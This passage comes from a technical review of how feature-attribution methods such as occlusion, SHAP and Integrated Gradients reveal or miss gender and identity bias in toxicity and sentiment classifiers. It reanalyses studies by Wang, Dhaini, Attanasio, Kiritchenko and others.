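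A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Let x be 1 for a white pixel and 0 for a black one, and let the classifier compute f = 0.5x. For a white pixel, input times gradient gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the encoding is inverted to x′ = 1 − x, the same classifier becomes f = 0.5 − 0.5x′. The white pixel now has the value 0, so its score is 0 × (−0.5) = 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same two scores, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second.

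In text, these methods similarly give higher scores to words whose embeddings are far from the baseline, but the distance of "she" or "woman" from the baseline may have little to do with toxicity.

Clark and colleagues tested only images, using one common type of image network, so their results don't show that the watermark effect occurs in text. Researchers could test for it by training three toxicity classifiers on different sets of comments, with "she" more common in toxic comments in the first set, equally common in toxic and harmless comments in the second, and absent from the third. If the first two classifiers' explanations highlighted "she" about equally strongly, the highlight would be weak evidence of what a classifier had learned.

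### Distortion from missing words

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all run the classifier on texts with words missing. If the classifier reacts to the gap itself, the method attributes that reaction to the missing word. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study this problem, known as missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly detects a brain tumour on a scan but switches to "healthy" when they mask irrelevant parts, even though the tumour is still visible.

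They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after random masking:

missingness bias = KL(class frequencies after masking ‖ class frequencies before masking)

Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 8 per cent of intact comments and 30 per cent of comments with half their words masked. With natural logarithms, the bias is

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.08) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.92) ≈ 0.21

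This measure would be zero if masking changed individual predictions but left the overall share of flagged comments the same.

Pronouns may be especially prone to wrong highlighting because they are often the subject of a sentence. For example, a classifier might learn to associate missing subjects with abuse, as in "is an idiot". Suppose it scores "She is late" at 0.1, but 0.3 when "She" is masked. Occlusion would then give "She" a score of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and a display that ignores signs would colour the word strongly. If "He" in "He is late" also got −0.2, a swap test would show that the classifier treats the two pronouns alike.

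To reduce the bias, Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a small correction to its raw output scores z:

R(z) = Wz + b

W and b are chosen so that the corrected prediction for a damaged input matches the original prediction for the intact one. In tests on medical images, tables and exam questions, this correction often reduced missingness bias more than retraining the whole model.

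It is less clear that the correction improves explanations. Sridhar and colleagues show better results for LIME and SHAP only on brain scans, measured by sufficiency. The correction trains the model to keep its prediction when parts of the input are missing, so sufficiency could improve even if the highlights stayed the same. The correction also does not depend on which word is missing, so it could offset a general drift towards "toxic", but not a shift that occurs only when the subject of a sentence is missing.

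### Gender gaps in the quality of explanations

Dhaini and colleagues directly compared explanations for male and female texts. They tested BERT, the smaller TinyBERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and FairBERTa, which was trained on text with altered gendered words so that the model would treat the genders more equally. The six attribution methods were gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, Integrated Gradients times input, LIME and SHAP.

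The texts came from three sources. The first was the male and female sentences of GECO, in both the all-words and subject-only versions, with gender as the label. The second was a set of 1,675 sentence pairs written by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly" and the same sentence about a man. The classifier predicted whether each sentence expressed a stereotype about the gender it mentioned. The third was COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants converted into short texts for predicting reoffending. It covers 4,997 men and 1,175 women, who are not paired.

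Seven metrics measured the quality of each explanation. Four were comprehensiveness, sufficiency and their soft versions. Two others, sparsity and the Gini index, measured how simple the explanation is. Sparsity is the share of tokens with a score of at least 0.1 in either direction, and the Gini index is higher when a few tokens account for most of the attribution. The last metric, sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation that a small change to the input can cause.

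For each combination of dataset, model, method, metric and training run, Dhaini and colleagues tested whether scores differed between male and female texts. They measured the size of the difference with Cohen's d:

d = (male average − female average) / √((male variance + female variance)/2)

A difference counted as considerable if d was at least 0.2 in either direction. Of 5,040 combinations, 3,647 (72.4 per cent) showed a statistically significant difference and 2,761 (54.8 per cent) showed a considerable one. The share with a considerable difference varied only moderately between methods.

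| Method | Combinations with a considerable gender difference |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients times input | 60% |
| SHAP | 59% |
| LIME | 57% |
| Gradient | 51.3% |
| Input times gradient | 51.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 49% |

If the explanations were equally good for male and female texts, only about 5 per cent of the tests should have come out significant. Chance therefore can't explain the result, but the 5,040 combinations are not independent. On the stereotype sentences, for example, many of the five repeated runs gave the same d to two decimal places.

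Differences were most common on GECO, where gender is the label. More than 95 per cent of GECO runs showed a significant difference on the soft metrics, compared with under 40 per cent on COMPAS and under 20 per cent on the stereotype sentences. On the ordinary versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, 63 per cent of COMPAS runs and 71.5 per cent of stereotype runs still showed a significant difference. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on how much gender influences the prediction.

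COMPAS is harder to interpret because the men and women in it differ in more than gender. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) shows the same problem in explanations that language models write for credit decisions. One model's explanations for women relabelled as men had an average sentiment score of 0.03, compared with 0.12 for actual men. Both groups were labelled as men, and the paper attributes the difference to the applicants' other characteristics.

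Dhaini and colleagues also suggest that larger models such as RoBERTa might reduce the gaps on COMPAS. But RoBERTa had a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1 on that dataset, which suggests that it gave the same answer for everyone. A classifier that ignores its input would show few gender differences.

### Does the model or the method cause the gap?

Wilming and colleagues attribute the uneven highlights in GECOBench to gender bias that BERT picked up in pre-training. To test this kind of explanation, Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 on GECO alone, starting from random weights. Based on the counts in their tables, about 83 per cent of these runs still showed a significant gender difference, compared with about 84 per cent of the GECO runs that used pre-trained versions of the two models.

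The gap can therefore appear without pre-training. This weakens the claim that any remaining asymmetry on GECO must come from pre-training. It doesn't contradict everything in GECOBench, since a network without pre-training can have better highlights on average and still have a gap between men and women.

Dhaini and colleagues also conclude that the methods themselves contribute to the gap. Their introduction goes further, describing the gap as "mainly influenced by the explanation methods". They reason that GECO treats the genders equally and that the trained classifiers are about equally accurate for both. BERT, for instance, was right on 99.6 per cent of male and 99.1 per cent of female all-words sentences.

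A classifier can be equally accurate on both classes and still process them differently. With only two classes, it can detect female words and predict "male" whenever there are none. Such a classifier could be right every time, although its predictions would depend heavily on "she" and not at all on "he".

Some arithmetic shows what this would do to comprehensiveness. Let p be the probability of "female" that the classifier gives to a sentence without its changed gendered words. The male and female forms are then identical, as Dhaini and colleagues point out themselves, so p is the same for both. If the classifier was almost certain about the intact sentences, and the method highlighted the gendered words, then

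comprehensiveness for the female form ≈ 1 − p

comprehensiveness for the male form ≈ 1 − (1 − p) = p

Comprehensiveness is equal for the female and male forms only if p, the probability the classifier gives to "female" once the gendered word is removed, is 0.5. Training doesn't keep p at 0.5, because every training sentence contains a gendered word. If p is 0.05, the classifier defaults to "male", and comprehensiveness is 0.95 for the female form but 0.05 for the male one. That gap would accurately describe the classifier.

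This is a hypothesis, and Dhaini and colleagues don't report p for their classifiers, but some of their results fit the hypothesis well. For GPT-2 on subject-only sentences, the gradient showed a significant gender difference on one metric in all five runs. The average d was 0.29, with a standard deviation of 3.90. Five positive values with that average could not have a standard deviation above 0.65, so the difference must have favoured men in some runs and women in others. A fixed bias in the method towards one gender's words would not change direction between runs, but the default class could easily depend on the random seed. Dhaini and colleagues also observe that the direction of the faithfulness gaps often depends more on the model than on the method.

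Other results fit this hypothesis less well. The pre-trained BERT leaned more consistently towards one gender, and Dhaini and colleagues found similar directions after training from scratch. The hypothesis doesn't explain why one gender would become the default more often than the other. It also applies less directly to COMPAS, where gender has only a weak influence.

The choice of attribution method has some effect on whether a gender difference appears. For RoBERTa on GECO, the gradient and Integrated Gradients never showed a significant gender difference in sparsity or the Gini index, while LIME showed one in all 20 cases and SHAP in 19. All four methods explained the same classifiers, so the classifiers alone can't account for this contrast. LIME and SHAP may be at fault, or the contrast may arise because they test the classifier on sentences with the gendered words removed, which would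 expose any class it predicts by default.

Adding training sentences with masked gendered words, labelled male and female equally often, would test whether the default class causes the gap, because it would push p towards 0.5. If the gap remained, it would be clearer that the methods cause it.

The same question arises for toxicity classifiers, which probably treat "harmless" as the default because only abuse has typical words. If texts about one gender were harmless more often in a test set, the explanations for those texts could score worse on comprehensiveness even if the attribution method worked perfectly and the classifier ignored gender.

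### Unequal quality is not a wrong highlight

A gap in any of these metrics also doesn't mean that a method highlighted the wrong word. In the example with p = 0.05, a method might highlight "she" in one sentence and "he" in the other. Both highlights are correct by GECO's standard, but their comprehensiveness differs by 0.9. A method that highlighted only the full stop would be wrong in both sentences and might show no gap.

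Dhaini and colleagues chose metrics that don't require a known correct answer, so that they could also use texts without one. Their 72.4 per cent is therefore the share of combinations in which explanation quality differed by gender, not how often a method highlighted a gendered word by mistake. None of their tasks involved toxicity or sentiment.

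## Whether highlighted identity terms reveal biased toxicity predictions

Wang and colleagues tested whether high attribution scores on identity terms coincide with biased predictions in toxicity classifiers. They counted a prediction as biased if it changed when a term for another group replaced the original term.

Wang and colleagues used Civil Comments and the data from a 2019 Jigsaw competition, and selected comments that mention race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). Both datasets come from the same comment platform, so finding similar results on both is only weak confirmation. They left out comments that refer to a group by a slur, because a slur can be valid evidence of toxicity. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted Llama 3.2 and two sizes of Qwen3 with a definition of hate speech. They explained the predictions with 11 attribution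 methods in 16 variants.

### Comparing a highlight with a swap test

A comment can contain several identity terms. Wang and colleagues take the score with the largest absolute value:

sensitive token reliance = aⱼ, for the identity term j with the largest |aⱼ|

They measure the bias of a prediction by its individual unfairness, which is a swap test on a single text:

IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|

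Here f is the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the original text x, and each x′ is a version of the text that names one of the other groups. With three groups, the average can hide bias. If the Christian version of a comment scores 0.2 lower than the Muslim one and the Jewish version scores 0.2 higher, the Muslim version has an individual unfairness of zero. This can't happen in the tests for race and gender, which compare only two groups.

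Two sentences from the misogyny study by Attanasio and colleagues show that individual unfairness and occlusion can agree or disagree. The classifier gave "Ann is in the kitchen" a probability of 0.53 and "David is in the kitchen" a probability of 0.14. Each sentence is the swapped version of the other, so both have an individual unfairness of 0.39. Erasing the name leaves "is in the kitchen", which scores about 0.13, so the probability falls by 0.40 for "Ann" but only 0.01 for "David". Occlusion therefore reveals the bias only in the first sentence.

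Wang and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between reliance and individual unfairness separately for each group and predicted class, then averaged the absolute values. They call this average the fairness correlation. A high value means, for example, that among flagged comments about women, those with a stronger highlight on the gendered word tend to have scores that change more when the comment is changed to be about men.

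### Which methods tracked biased predictions

The table shows the fairness correlation for race on Civil Comments. It also shows comprehensiveness, which is how much the predicted probability drops when the highest-scoring words are masked. "Norm" and "mean" are the two ways to combine the scores of a token's embedding into one number.

| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3 | Comprehensiveness, BERT (points) |
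|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, norm | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| Input times gradient, norm | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.9 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.7 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.4 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 |
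| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

Occlusion worked best for BERT, and norm-based gradient methods worked best for Qwen3. Wang and colleagues found that these methods also generally did well for the other kinds of bias, and concluded that explanations can be effective for detecting biased predictions.

That summary is fair for BERT but generous for Qwen3. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 43 per cent of the variation in individual unfairness, and one of 0.32 for about 10 per cent. Because the calculation averages absolute values, even random scores would get a small positive result. If the 4,000 race examples for Qwen3 split evenly into four pairs of group and class, random scores would average about 0.025, and SHAP did no better than that.

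Attanasio and colleagues had recommended SHAP for misogyny classifiers, so its poor result is surprising. SHAP estimates its scores by running the classifier on a sample of altered copies of the text. In Wang and colleagues' timings, it took less than half as long as occlusion, which needs only one classifier run per token, so it probably used few samples. Using few samples makes the scores noisy, so SHAP might have done better with more.

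### Why the sign of a score matters

Individual unfairness measures the size of the change in a classifier's score when the gender word is swapped, but not its direction. Suppose a classifier flags three comments about women. Compared with "man", the word "woman" raises the toxicity score of the first by 0.2, lowers that of the second by 0.2 and leaves the third unchanged. The individual unfairness is then 0.2, 0.2 and 0. An explanation method that recovers these effects exactly would give "woman" scores of +0.2, −0.2 and 0, which have a correlation of zero with the unfairness. The absolute values of those scores have a correlation of 1 with it.

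Wang and colleagues argue that mean-based scores failed because they must correctly show the direction, or sign, of each word's contribution, while norm-based scores and attention weights don't show direction. But signs can't be the whole explanation, because occlusion scores did almost as well with signs as without them.

Averaging causes a second problem. The mean of a token's gradients shows how the prediction would change if every number in the token's embedding rose by the same amount, but replacing "Black" with "white" changes those numbers by different amounts. Because positive and negative gradients cancel out in the mean, a word can also go unhighlighted only because of the choice of formula.

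### Does a high score point to the identity term or to an undecided classifier?

Some of the correlation may have little to do with identity terms. A classifier usually converts a raw score z into a probability p, and a small change Δ in the raw score changes the probability by about

p(1 − p) × Δ

A small change Δ in the classifier's logit changes the predicted probability p by about p(1 − p)Δ, which is 0.25Δ at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01Δ at p = 0.99. Every word and every swap therefore has a larger effect on the probability when the classifier is undecided. If the attribution method explains the probability, reliance and individual unfairness would both be high for undecided predictions and low for confident ones, even if the classifier's logit reacted equally to the identity term in both.

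Two of Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they split Qwen3's predictions into halves by the norm of the gradient on the identity term, the average individual unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower. One would expect such a sharp contrast if Qwen3 was almost certain about half of the comments. They also found that raw scores worked better than normalised ones. Normalising within a text would remove the general effect of uncertainty, because uncertainty affects all words alike.

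A good control would be to repeat the test with the score of a neutral word from the same comment, such as "the". If that score also predicted individual unfairness, the predictive power would not be specific to the identity term. The test would still be useful for finding predictions at risk, but highlight colours are usually scaled within each text, so readers can see that "woman" is the darkest word but not whether its raw score is high compared with other comments.

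### Why faithfulness did not predict usefulness

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between how faithful an explanation is and how well it reveals bias. With the signs removed, occlusion had the highest fairness correlation for BERT but almost the lowest comprehensiveness. Ignoring signs puts words that lowered the predicted probability among the top-ranked ones, and masking those words raises it. This lowers the comprehensiveness score, even though a word that wrongly makes a comment look harmless is also a sign of bias.

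Wang and colleagues give two further reasons. Faithfulness tests evaluate the scores of all words, but reliance depends only on the identity terms. The tests also mask words, whereas individual unfairness compares one group with another. Masking a word can have a different effect from replacing it with one for another group. In "David is in the kitchen", occlusion correctly showed that masking "David" made no difference to the score, but replacing it with "Ann" would have raised the score by 39 points.

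A method's good average score on comprehensiveness or sufficiency is a poor reason to trust its highlights on gendered words in particular. An unfaithful explanation is still not good evidence of bias.

### Gender effects were small for BERT but not for prompted models

The results look different when gender takes the place of race. The table shows the average individual unfairness on Civil Comments, in percentage points.

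| Classifier | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.17 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| RoBERTa | 2.56 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 2.13 | 2.94 | 3.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.55 | 2.41 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.27 | 3.40 | 4.74 |

For BERT, swapping the gender changed the predicted probability by an average of only 0.66 points, about a fifth of the effect for race. With an average this small, at most 6.6 per cent of the predictions could have changed by 10 points or more, and at most 1.3 per cent by 50 points or more. A classifier like this should rarely produce a case like "Ann is in the kitchen". Swapping gender affected the three prompted models about as much as swapping race, so the small effect does not hold for all toxicity classifiers.

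A highlight on "woman" can be faithful even if swapping the word for "man" barely changes the score. In Civil Comments, comments about women and comments about men were both toxic more often than average. If a classifier learned to raise its score by 0.2 for either word, swapping "woman" for "man" would not change the score, but removing "woman" would lower it by 0.2. The highlight would then be faithful and would reveal an unwanted reaction to any mention of gender, though not unequal treatment of women and men.

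A classifier can have other gender gaps even if it doesn't react to gendered words. BERT's false negative rate, the share of toxic comments it missed, differed by 12 points between comments about women and comments about men. Swapping the gendered words hardly changed its predictions, so most of the gap probably came from differences in the rest of the text, perhaps because abuse of one group was more indirect. An explanation could be correct about every "she" and "he" and still not show this gap. The gap also varied between models, and RoBERTa's was only 3 points on the same data.

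### Highlights did not identify the fairest classifier

A developer might also want to compare classifiers by how much they rely on identity terms. Wang and colleagues tested this with seven versions each of BERT and RoBERTa and four prompts for each language model. The versions included the original classifiers and others debiased in various ways. For each version, they averaged the absolute reliance scores over validation comments (500 for race or gender, 200 for religion) and compared the resulting ranking with individual unfairness on the test set.

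No attribution method consistently ranked versions of a classifier by fairness as well as measuring individual unfairness on the validation comments, which ranked the versions of the prompted models perfectly. Explanations were also worse at picking the fairest version. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes the attribution scores themselves, so a score of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in two versions. Comparing predictions from one classifier avoids this problem.

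Neither approach could predict which version would have the smallest gaps in accuracy, false positives or false negatives between groups. For those gaps, even measuring fairness directly on the validation comments gave rankings no better than chance.

The comparison also raises a doubt about using highlights to detect bias. Automatic calculation of sensitive token reliance requires a list of identity terms, which is most of what a swap test requires. The swap test measures the effect directly and is often faster. For Qwen3-4B, occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment, while one run that recorded the attention weights took 0.11 seconds. A gender swap needs only one extra run. Highlights are more useful when a word has no obvious replacement or when nobody has thought to list it.

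### The model's own account

Researchers can also ask a language model directly whether its predictions are biased. Wang and colleagues showed Qwen3-4B its own predictions on 4,000 race examples and asked whether each relied on bias or stereotypes. It labeled only 86 as biased, all of them "toxic" predictions. Their average individual unfairness was 0.065 points, compared with 2.59 for the rest, so the predictions Qwen3 labeled as biased were on average less biased than the others.

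In a second version, the model picked the five words that best explained the prediction, and Wang and colleagues checked whether an identity term was among them.

| Way of finding biased predictions | Number flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
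| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient norm, upper half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, answered the direct question better, but the simple gradient rule separated biased from unbiased predictions most clearly. The two tasks are not quite the same, though, because a reader can judge that a prediction involves no stereotype even if a swap would move its probability by several points. The judge also cannot tell from the text how undecided the classifier was. Both judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

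Wang and colleagues left out models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because attribution methods assigned most of the importance to the reasoning steps and little to the comment. This limits how far their results apply to current systems. In a reasoning model, the word "woman" could change the reasoning, and therefore the answer, without being strongly highlighted.

### Missing and spurious highlights in single texts

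Large tests show how often highlights and bias occur together, but not what the mistakes look like. Attanasio and colleagues examined individual texts using BERT classifiers trained on 4,000 English and 5,000 Italian tweets. For example, Integrated Gradients failed to identify the decisive word in "You are a smart woman".

Another of their examples is a tweet that insults a boy with a vulgar word for female genitals. The annotators labelled it non-misogynous because the target is male, but the classifier gave it a 0.78 probability of misogyny. The target's gender is relevant to the label, so a good classifier would have used "boy" to avoid the mistake. This classifier hardly used the word, since erasing it raised the probability by only 0.8 percentage points. Yet Integrated Gradients gave "boy" a score of −0.60, by far the largest in magnitude in the tweet. Attanasio and colleagues count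 this explanation as faithful because the sign is correct, but the size is badly misleading because it suggests that the classifier took the target's gender into account.

The insult was the real cause of the error. The classifier labeled almost every test tweet containing it as misogynous, and the false positive rate among these tweets was 0.93, compared with 0.49 overall. A developer who saw only the strong score on "boy" would have wrongly attributed the error to that word.

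Some highlights that look spurious may be correct. In an abusive tweet with several vulgar words, SHAP gave the first one a score of 0.24, although erasing it changed the probability by only 0.02. Attanasio and colleagues call this highlight unfaithful. But the other vulgar words may have been enough for the prediction by themselves, in which case erasing any one vulgar word would have little effect even if the classifier used them all. SHAP also uses texts with several words missing, so it can detect a contribution that single erasures miss.

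This study's evidence is suggestive but too narrow to generalize. It covers only a few texts, and Attanasio and colleagues wrote some of them to provoke bias and judged plausibility by their own expectations. The English classifier was also fairly weak, with an F1 score of 69 per cent.

Dhara and Sheth looked at false positives from ordinary comments, where SHAP sometimes highlighted a single word. One of these comments sarcastically calls Hillary Clinton "Lady" and accuses her of looking down on the masses. The study doesn't show whether the classifier reacted to her gender, the politics or the sarcasm. Changing only the word "Lady" would be a simple first test.

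Dhara and Sheth didn't count how often identity terms received the highest score. They could have compared how often a gendered word scored highest in false positives and in correctly passed comments. A higher rate in the false positives would have been a reason to suspect the classifier of bias, though not proof. They describe SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for missed abuse as weak and spread out, so an explanation may not help identify what the classifier overlooked.

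### Biases that show up only in the training texts

Highlights can only mark words in the text being explained. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) tried to overcome this limit by tracing a prediction back to the training data. The method finds the training texts that most influenced a prediction, then highlights the words that made those texts influential.

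They trained BERT on 5,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic, then collected the words that most often received high scores for misclassified tweets, leaving out words on a list of hate terms. Ordinary highlights most often marked the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". Highlights in the training texts most often marked "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

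To check these words, Pezeshkpour and colleagues masked each one in the tweets that contained it and counted how often the predicted label changed. Masking "white" changed 33.3 per cent of predictions, more than any other word they tested, compared with 1.8 per cent for a random word. The list based on ordinary highlights did not include "white".

Gradient methods could have highlighted "white" strongly in every tweet where it appeared without the word making the list, because the list favours frequent words and "white" is much rarer than a full stop. Some of the effect may be legitimate, since "white trash" is an insult, although masking "trash" changed only 5 per cent of predictions.

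The experiment also shows that an odd-looking highlight can be faithful. Masking "the" changed 12.7 per cent of predictions, seven times the rate for a random word, so this classifier did depend on it. A moderator would probably mistake such a highlight for noise from the attribution method.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then tested whether people could use explanations to find a bias. They planted false clues in film reviews for a sentiment classifier. In one version, they kept male pronouns only in positive training reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and replaced the rest with "they". In the other versions, the clues were first names or neutral adjectives. Nine graduate students with experience of similar models each saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could also try their own texts on the classifier.

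The students identified 31.6 per cent of the planted clues with Integrated Gradients highlights, 47.0 per cent with highlighted training texts, and only 3.7 per cent with training texts without highlights. They missed most of the clues in every condition, even though they were specialists and knew there was something to find. These averages combine all three kinds of clue, so the success rate for pronouns alone could be higher or lower.

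### When the context carries the bias

A classifier can also be biased on comments that contain no identity term. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* calls this indirect bias, in contrast to direct bias, where the classifier relies on the identity term itself. Its example is a harmless sentence about followers of the Quran. A classifier that has learned not to react to "Muslim" may still flag the sentence because of "quran". A check for highlights on "Muslim" would miss this bias, and so would a swap test that replaces only listed identity terms.

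The kitchen sentences show a similar effect for gender. Erasing "kitchen" lowered the predicted probability of misogyny by 24 points when the subject was Ann but by only 7 when it was David. Swapping the names reveals this bias, but a remark that someone belongs in the kitchen might contain no name or pronoun to swap.

To measure indirect bias, the paper trains a second BERT model to predict gender from the same texts. It then adds up the attention weights for each word in both models and selects the top k per cent of words from each. The overlap between the two selections is

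J = number of words in both selections / number of words in either

The final measure is the area under the curve of J as k goes from 0 to 100 per cent. A large area means that the toxicity or sentiment classifier attends to the same words as the gender classifier. The paper treats an area of about 0.5 as a sign of little indirect bias.

The printed formula for adding up attention contains an error. It sums the attention weights from each word, which always add up to one, so every word would score exactly 144 in a BERT with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The published scores vary, so the software presumably sums the attention each word receives.

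The experiments used 33,600 Amazon book reviews, with the reviewer's gender guessed from the name, and 21,000 Jigsaw comments about men or women. An ordinary BERT had an area of 0.775 on the reviews and 0.740 on the comments. Adversarial training, which penalises BERT when another network can guess the gender from its predictions, reduced the gap between the genders in the share of positive predictions on the reviews from 19 to 7 points. It reduced the corresponding gap on the comments from 19 to 3 points. But the areas fell only to 0.727 and 0.712. The paper concludes that a classifier can make similar predictions for both genders and still base them on gendered context.

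The book reviews are better evidence because most of them don't state the reviewer's gender. In the Jigsaw comments, both models can use the words "men" and "women" directly, so the overlap reflects both direct and indirect bias. The selection of comments is also unusual, because toxicity was about 20 percentage points more common in comments about women than in those about men, whereas in the full Civil Comments data it was slightly less common for women.

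It is also unclear how much overlap one should expect without any bias. For two random selections, J is k/(2 − k), with k as a fraction, and the area is

∫₀¹ k/(2 − k) dk = 2 ln 2 − 1 ≈ 0.39

The measured areas are far above this, but the two models are not random. Both started from the same pre-trained BERT, which may attend strongly to the same punctuation marks or opening words whatever the task. Comparing them with a third BERT, trained on a task unrelated to gender, would show how much of the overlap comes from this shared starting point. Without that comparison, an area of 0.74 could reflect gendered context, attention patterns from pre-training, or both.

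## Gendered words in sentiment analysis

A sentiment score should reflect how favourable a text is, which normally doesn't depend on the gender of the people in it. "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" is as negative as the same sentence about a dad. A few gendered words, such as "diva", express a judgement, but "she", "aunt" and "actress" don't. Researchers can therefore test a sentiment classifier with sentences that differ only in gender, and a consistent difference in their scores suggests a flaw in the classifier.

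They have done this many times since 2018, but there is much less direct evidence about wrong highlights in sentiment analysis than in toxicity detection. Wang and colleagues compared highlights with swap tests on thousands of toxicity predictions. Most sentiment studies have used either highlights or swap tests, and none seems to have measured how often an explanation method highlights "she" when the classifier ignores the word. Wilming and colleagues' call for caution with sentiment tools therefore still rests mostly on analogy.

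### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built the standard test, the Equity Evaluation Corpus. It has 8,640 sentences made from eleven templates, such as "___ made me feel ___" and "I saw ___ in the market". They filled the first gap with typical first names or with matching phrases such as "my sister" and "my brother", and the second gap, if there was one, with words for anger, fear, joy or sadness.

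Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 entries from 50 teams in a competition to score emotion and sentiment in tweets. The teams ran their systems on the sentences without knowing what the sentences were for. For each entry, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores and tested whether the average difference between the genders was significant.

| Score predicted | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
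|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |

Most sentiment entries rated the sentences about women as more favourable. The average gaps were small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest single gap was 0.34.

An entry with no significant difference could still have scores that varied strongly with gender, because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. On anger, these entries had average gaps of about 0.04 in both directions, roughly twice as large as the gaps in the entries that consistently favoured women.

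The significance tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 1,584 comparisons reuse the same ten phrase pairs and one pair of name groups 144 times each, so a system that reacts only to "mom" could look biased towards women in general.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not establish the cause, but one result suggests it was the training data. A baseline that used only word counts from the competition's tweets also tended to give women higher sentiment scores. The baseline had no pre-trained component that could have supplied the association.

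### Film reviews rewritten for each gender

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, used 25,000 real film reviews from the website IMDB instead of templates. They made two versions of each review, one with every listed gendered word in its male form and one with every word in its female form. For review i, the gap is

gap(i) = score of male version − score of female version

They then averaged the gaps in two ways:

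total bias = Σ gap(i) / N

absolute bias = Σ |gap(i)| / N

If one review has a gap of +0.10 and another −0.10, the total bias is 0 and the absolute bias is 0.10.

Jentzsch and Turan fine-tuned seven models from the BERT family on the original reviews, on reviews without gendered words, and on a balanced set containing male and female versions of every review. They did this with three lists of gendered words, one of pronouns, one of family words, and one of 341 word pairs of all kinds. Of the 63 results, 57 were highly significant. In 41 of these the model favoured the male versions, and in 16 the female versions. The table shows some results for the longest list, in percentage points, averaged over the reviews whose score changed.

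| Model | Absolute bias, original | Total bias, original | Absolute bias, balanced | Total bias, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| BERT large | 0.82 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.15 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ALBERT large | 1.72 | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.34 |

Even the largest of these effects is under two points. Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge that with 25,000 reviews, a tiny difference can be highly statistically significant. Film reviews are also long, so the many other words can dilute the effect of a few pronouns.

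They conclude that the bias comes from the pre-trained models, because changing the fine-tuning data made no considerable difference. This is fair for the absolute bias of BERT base, but less so for the total bias, which balancing the data brought closer to zero in 15 of 21 comparisons across all models and word lists. Fine-tuning data may therefore influence which gender a classifier favours, even if the scores of individual reviews still change when their gendered words are swapped.

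Some of the measured bias may have nothing to do with gender. The longest list includes "god", which occurs 5,324 times in the reviews, so "oh my god" presumably becomes "oh my goddess" in the female version. The list also includes "actors", and changing it to "actresses" turns praise for a whole cast into praise for only the women. Odd replacements like these may partly explain why the longest list gave the largest gaps in most conditions.

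### Newer classifiers and language models

Sentiment models in use today still show gender gaps. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, tested 14 popular models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They counted a pair of sentences as failed if the model gave them different labels or scores more than 0.2 apart. In the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 4.7 per cent of the gender pairs failed, compared with 7.2 per cent of the race pairs. Several of the models were trained for financial news or for emotions, so the average may not describe ordinary sentiment classifiers well. A useful control would swap two neutral words, such as "neighbour" and "colleague", and count how often that also moves the score by more than 0.2.

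A model can pass a swap test on one wording and fail it on another. Kardkovács and colleagues used a language model to write new test sentences and then rephrase them. A sentence about someone who "immersed himself/herself in coding" showed no gap, but a version that began with "Immersed in coding" did. On average, replacing words revealed bias in about 51 cases per model where the original sentence had shown none, and changing the grammar did so in about 8.

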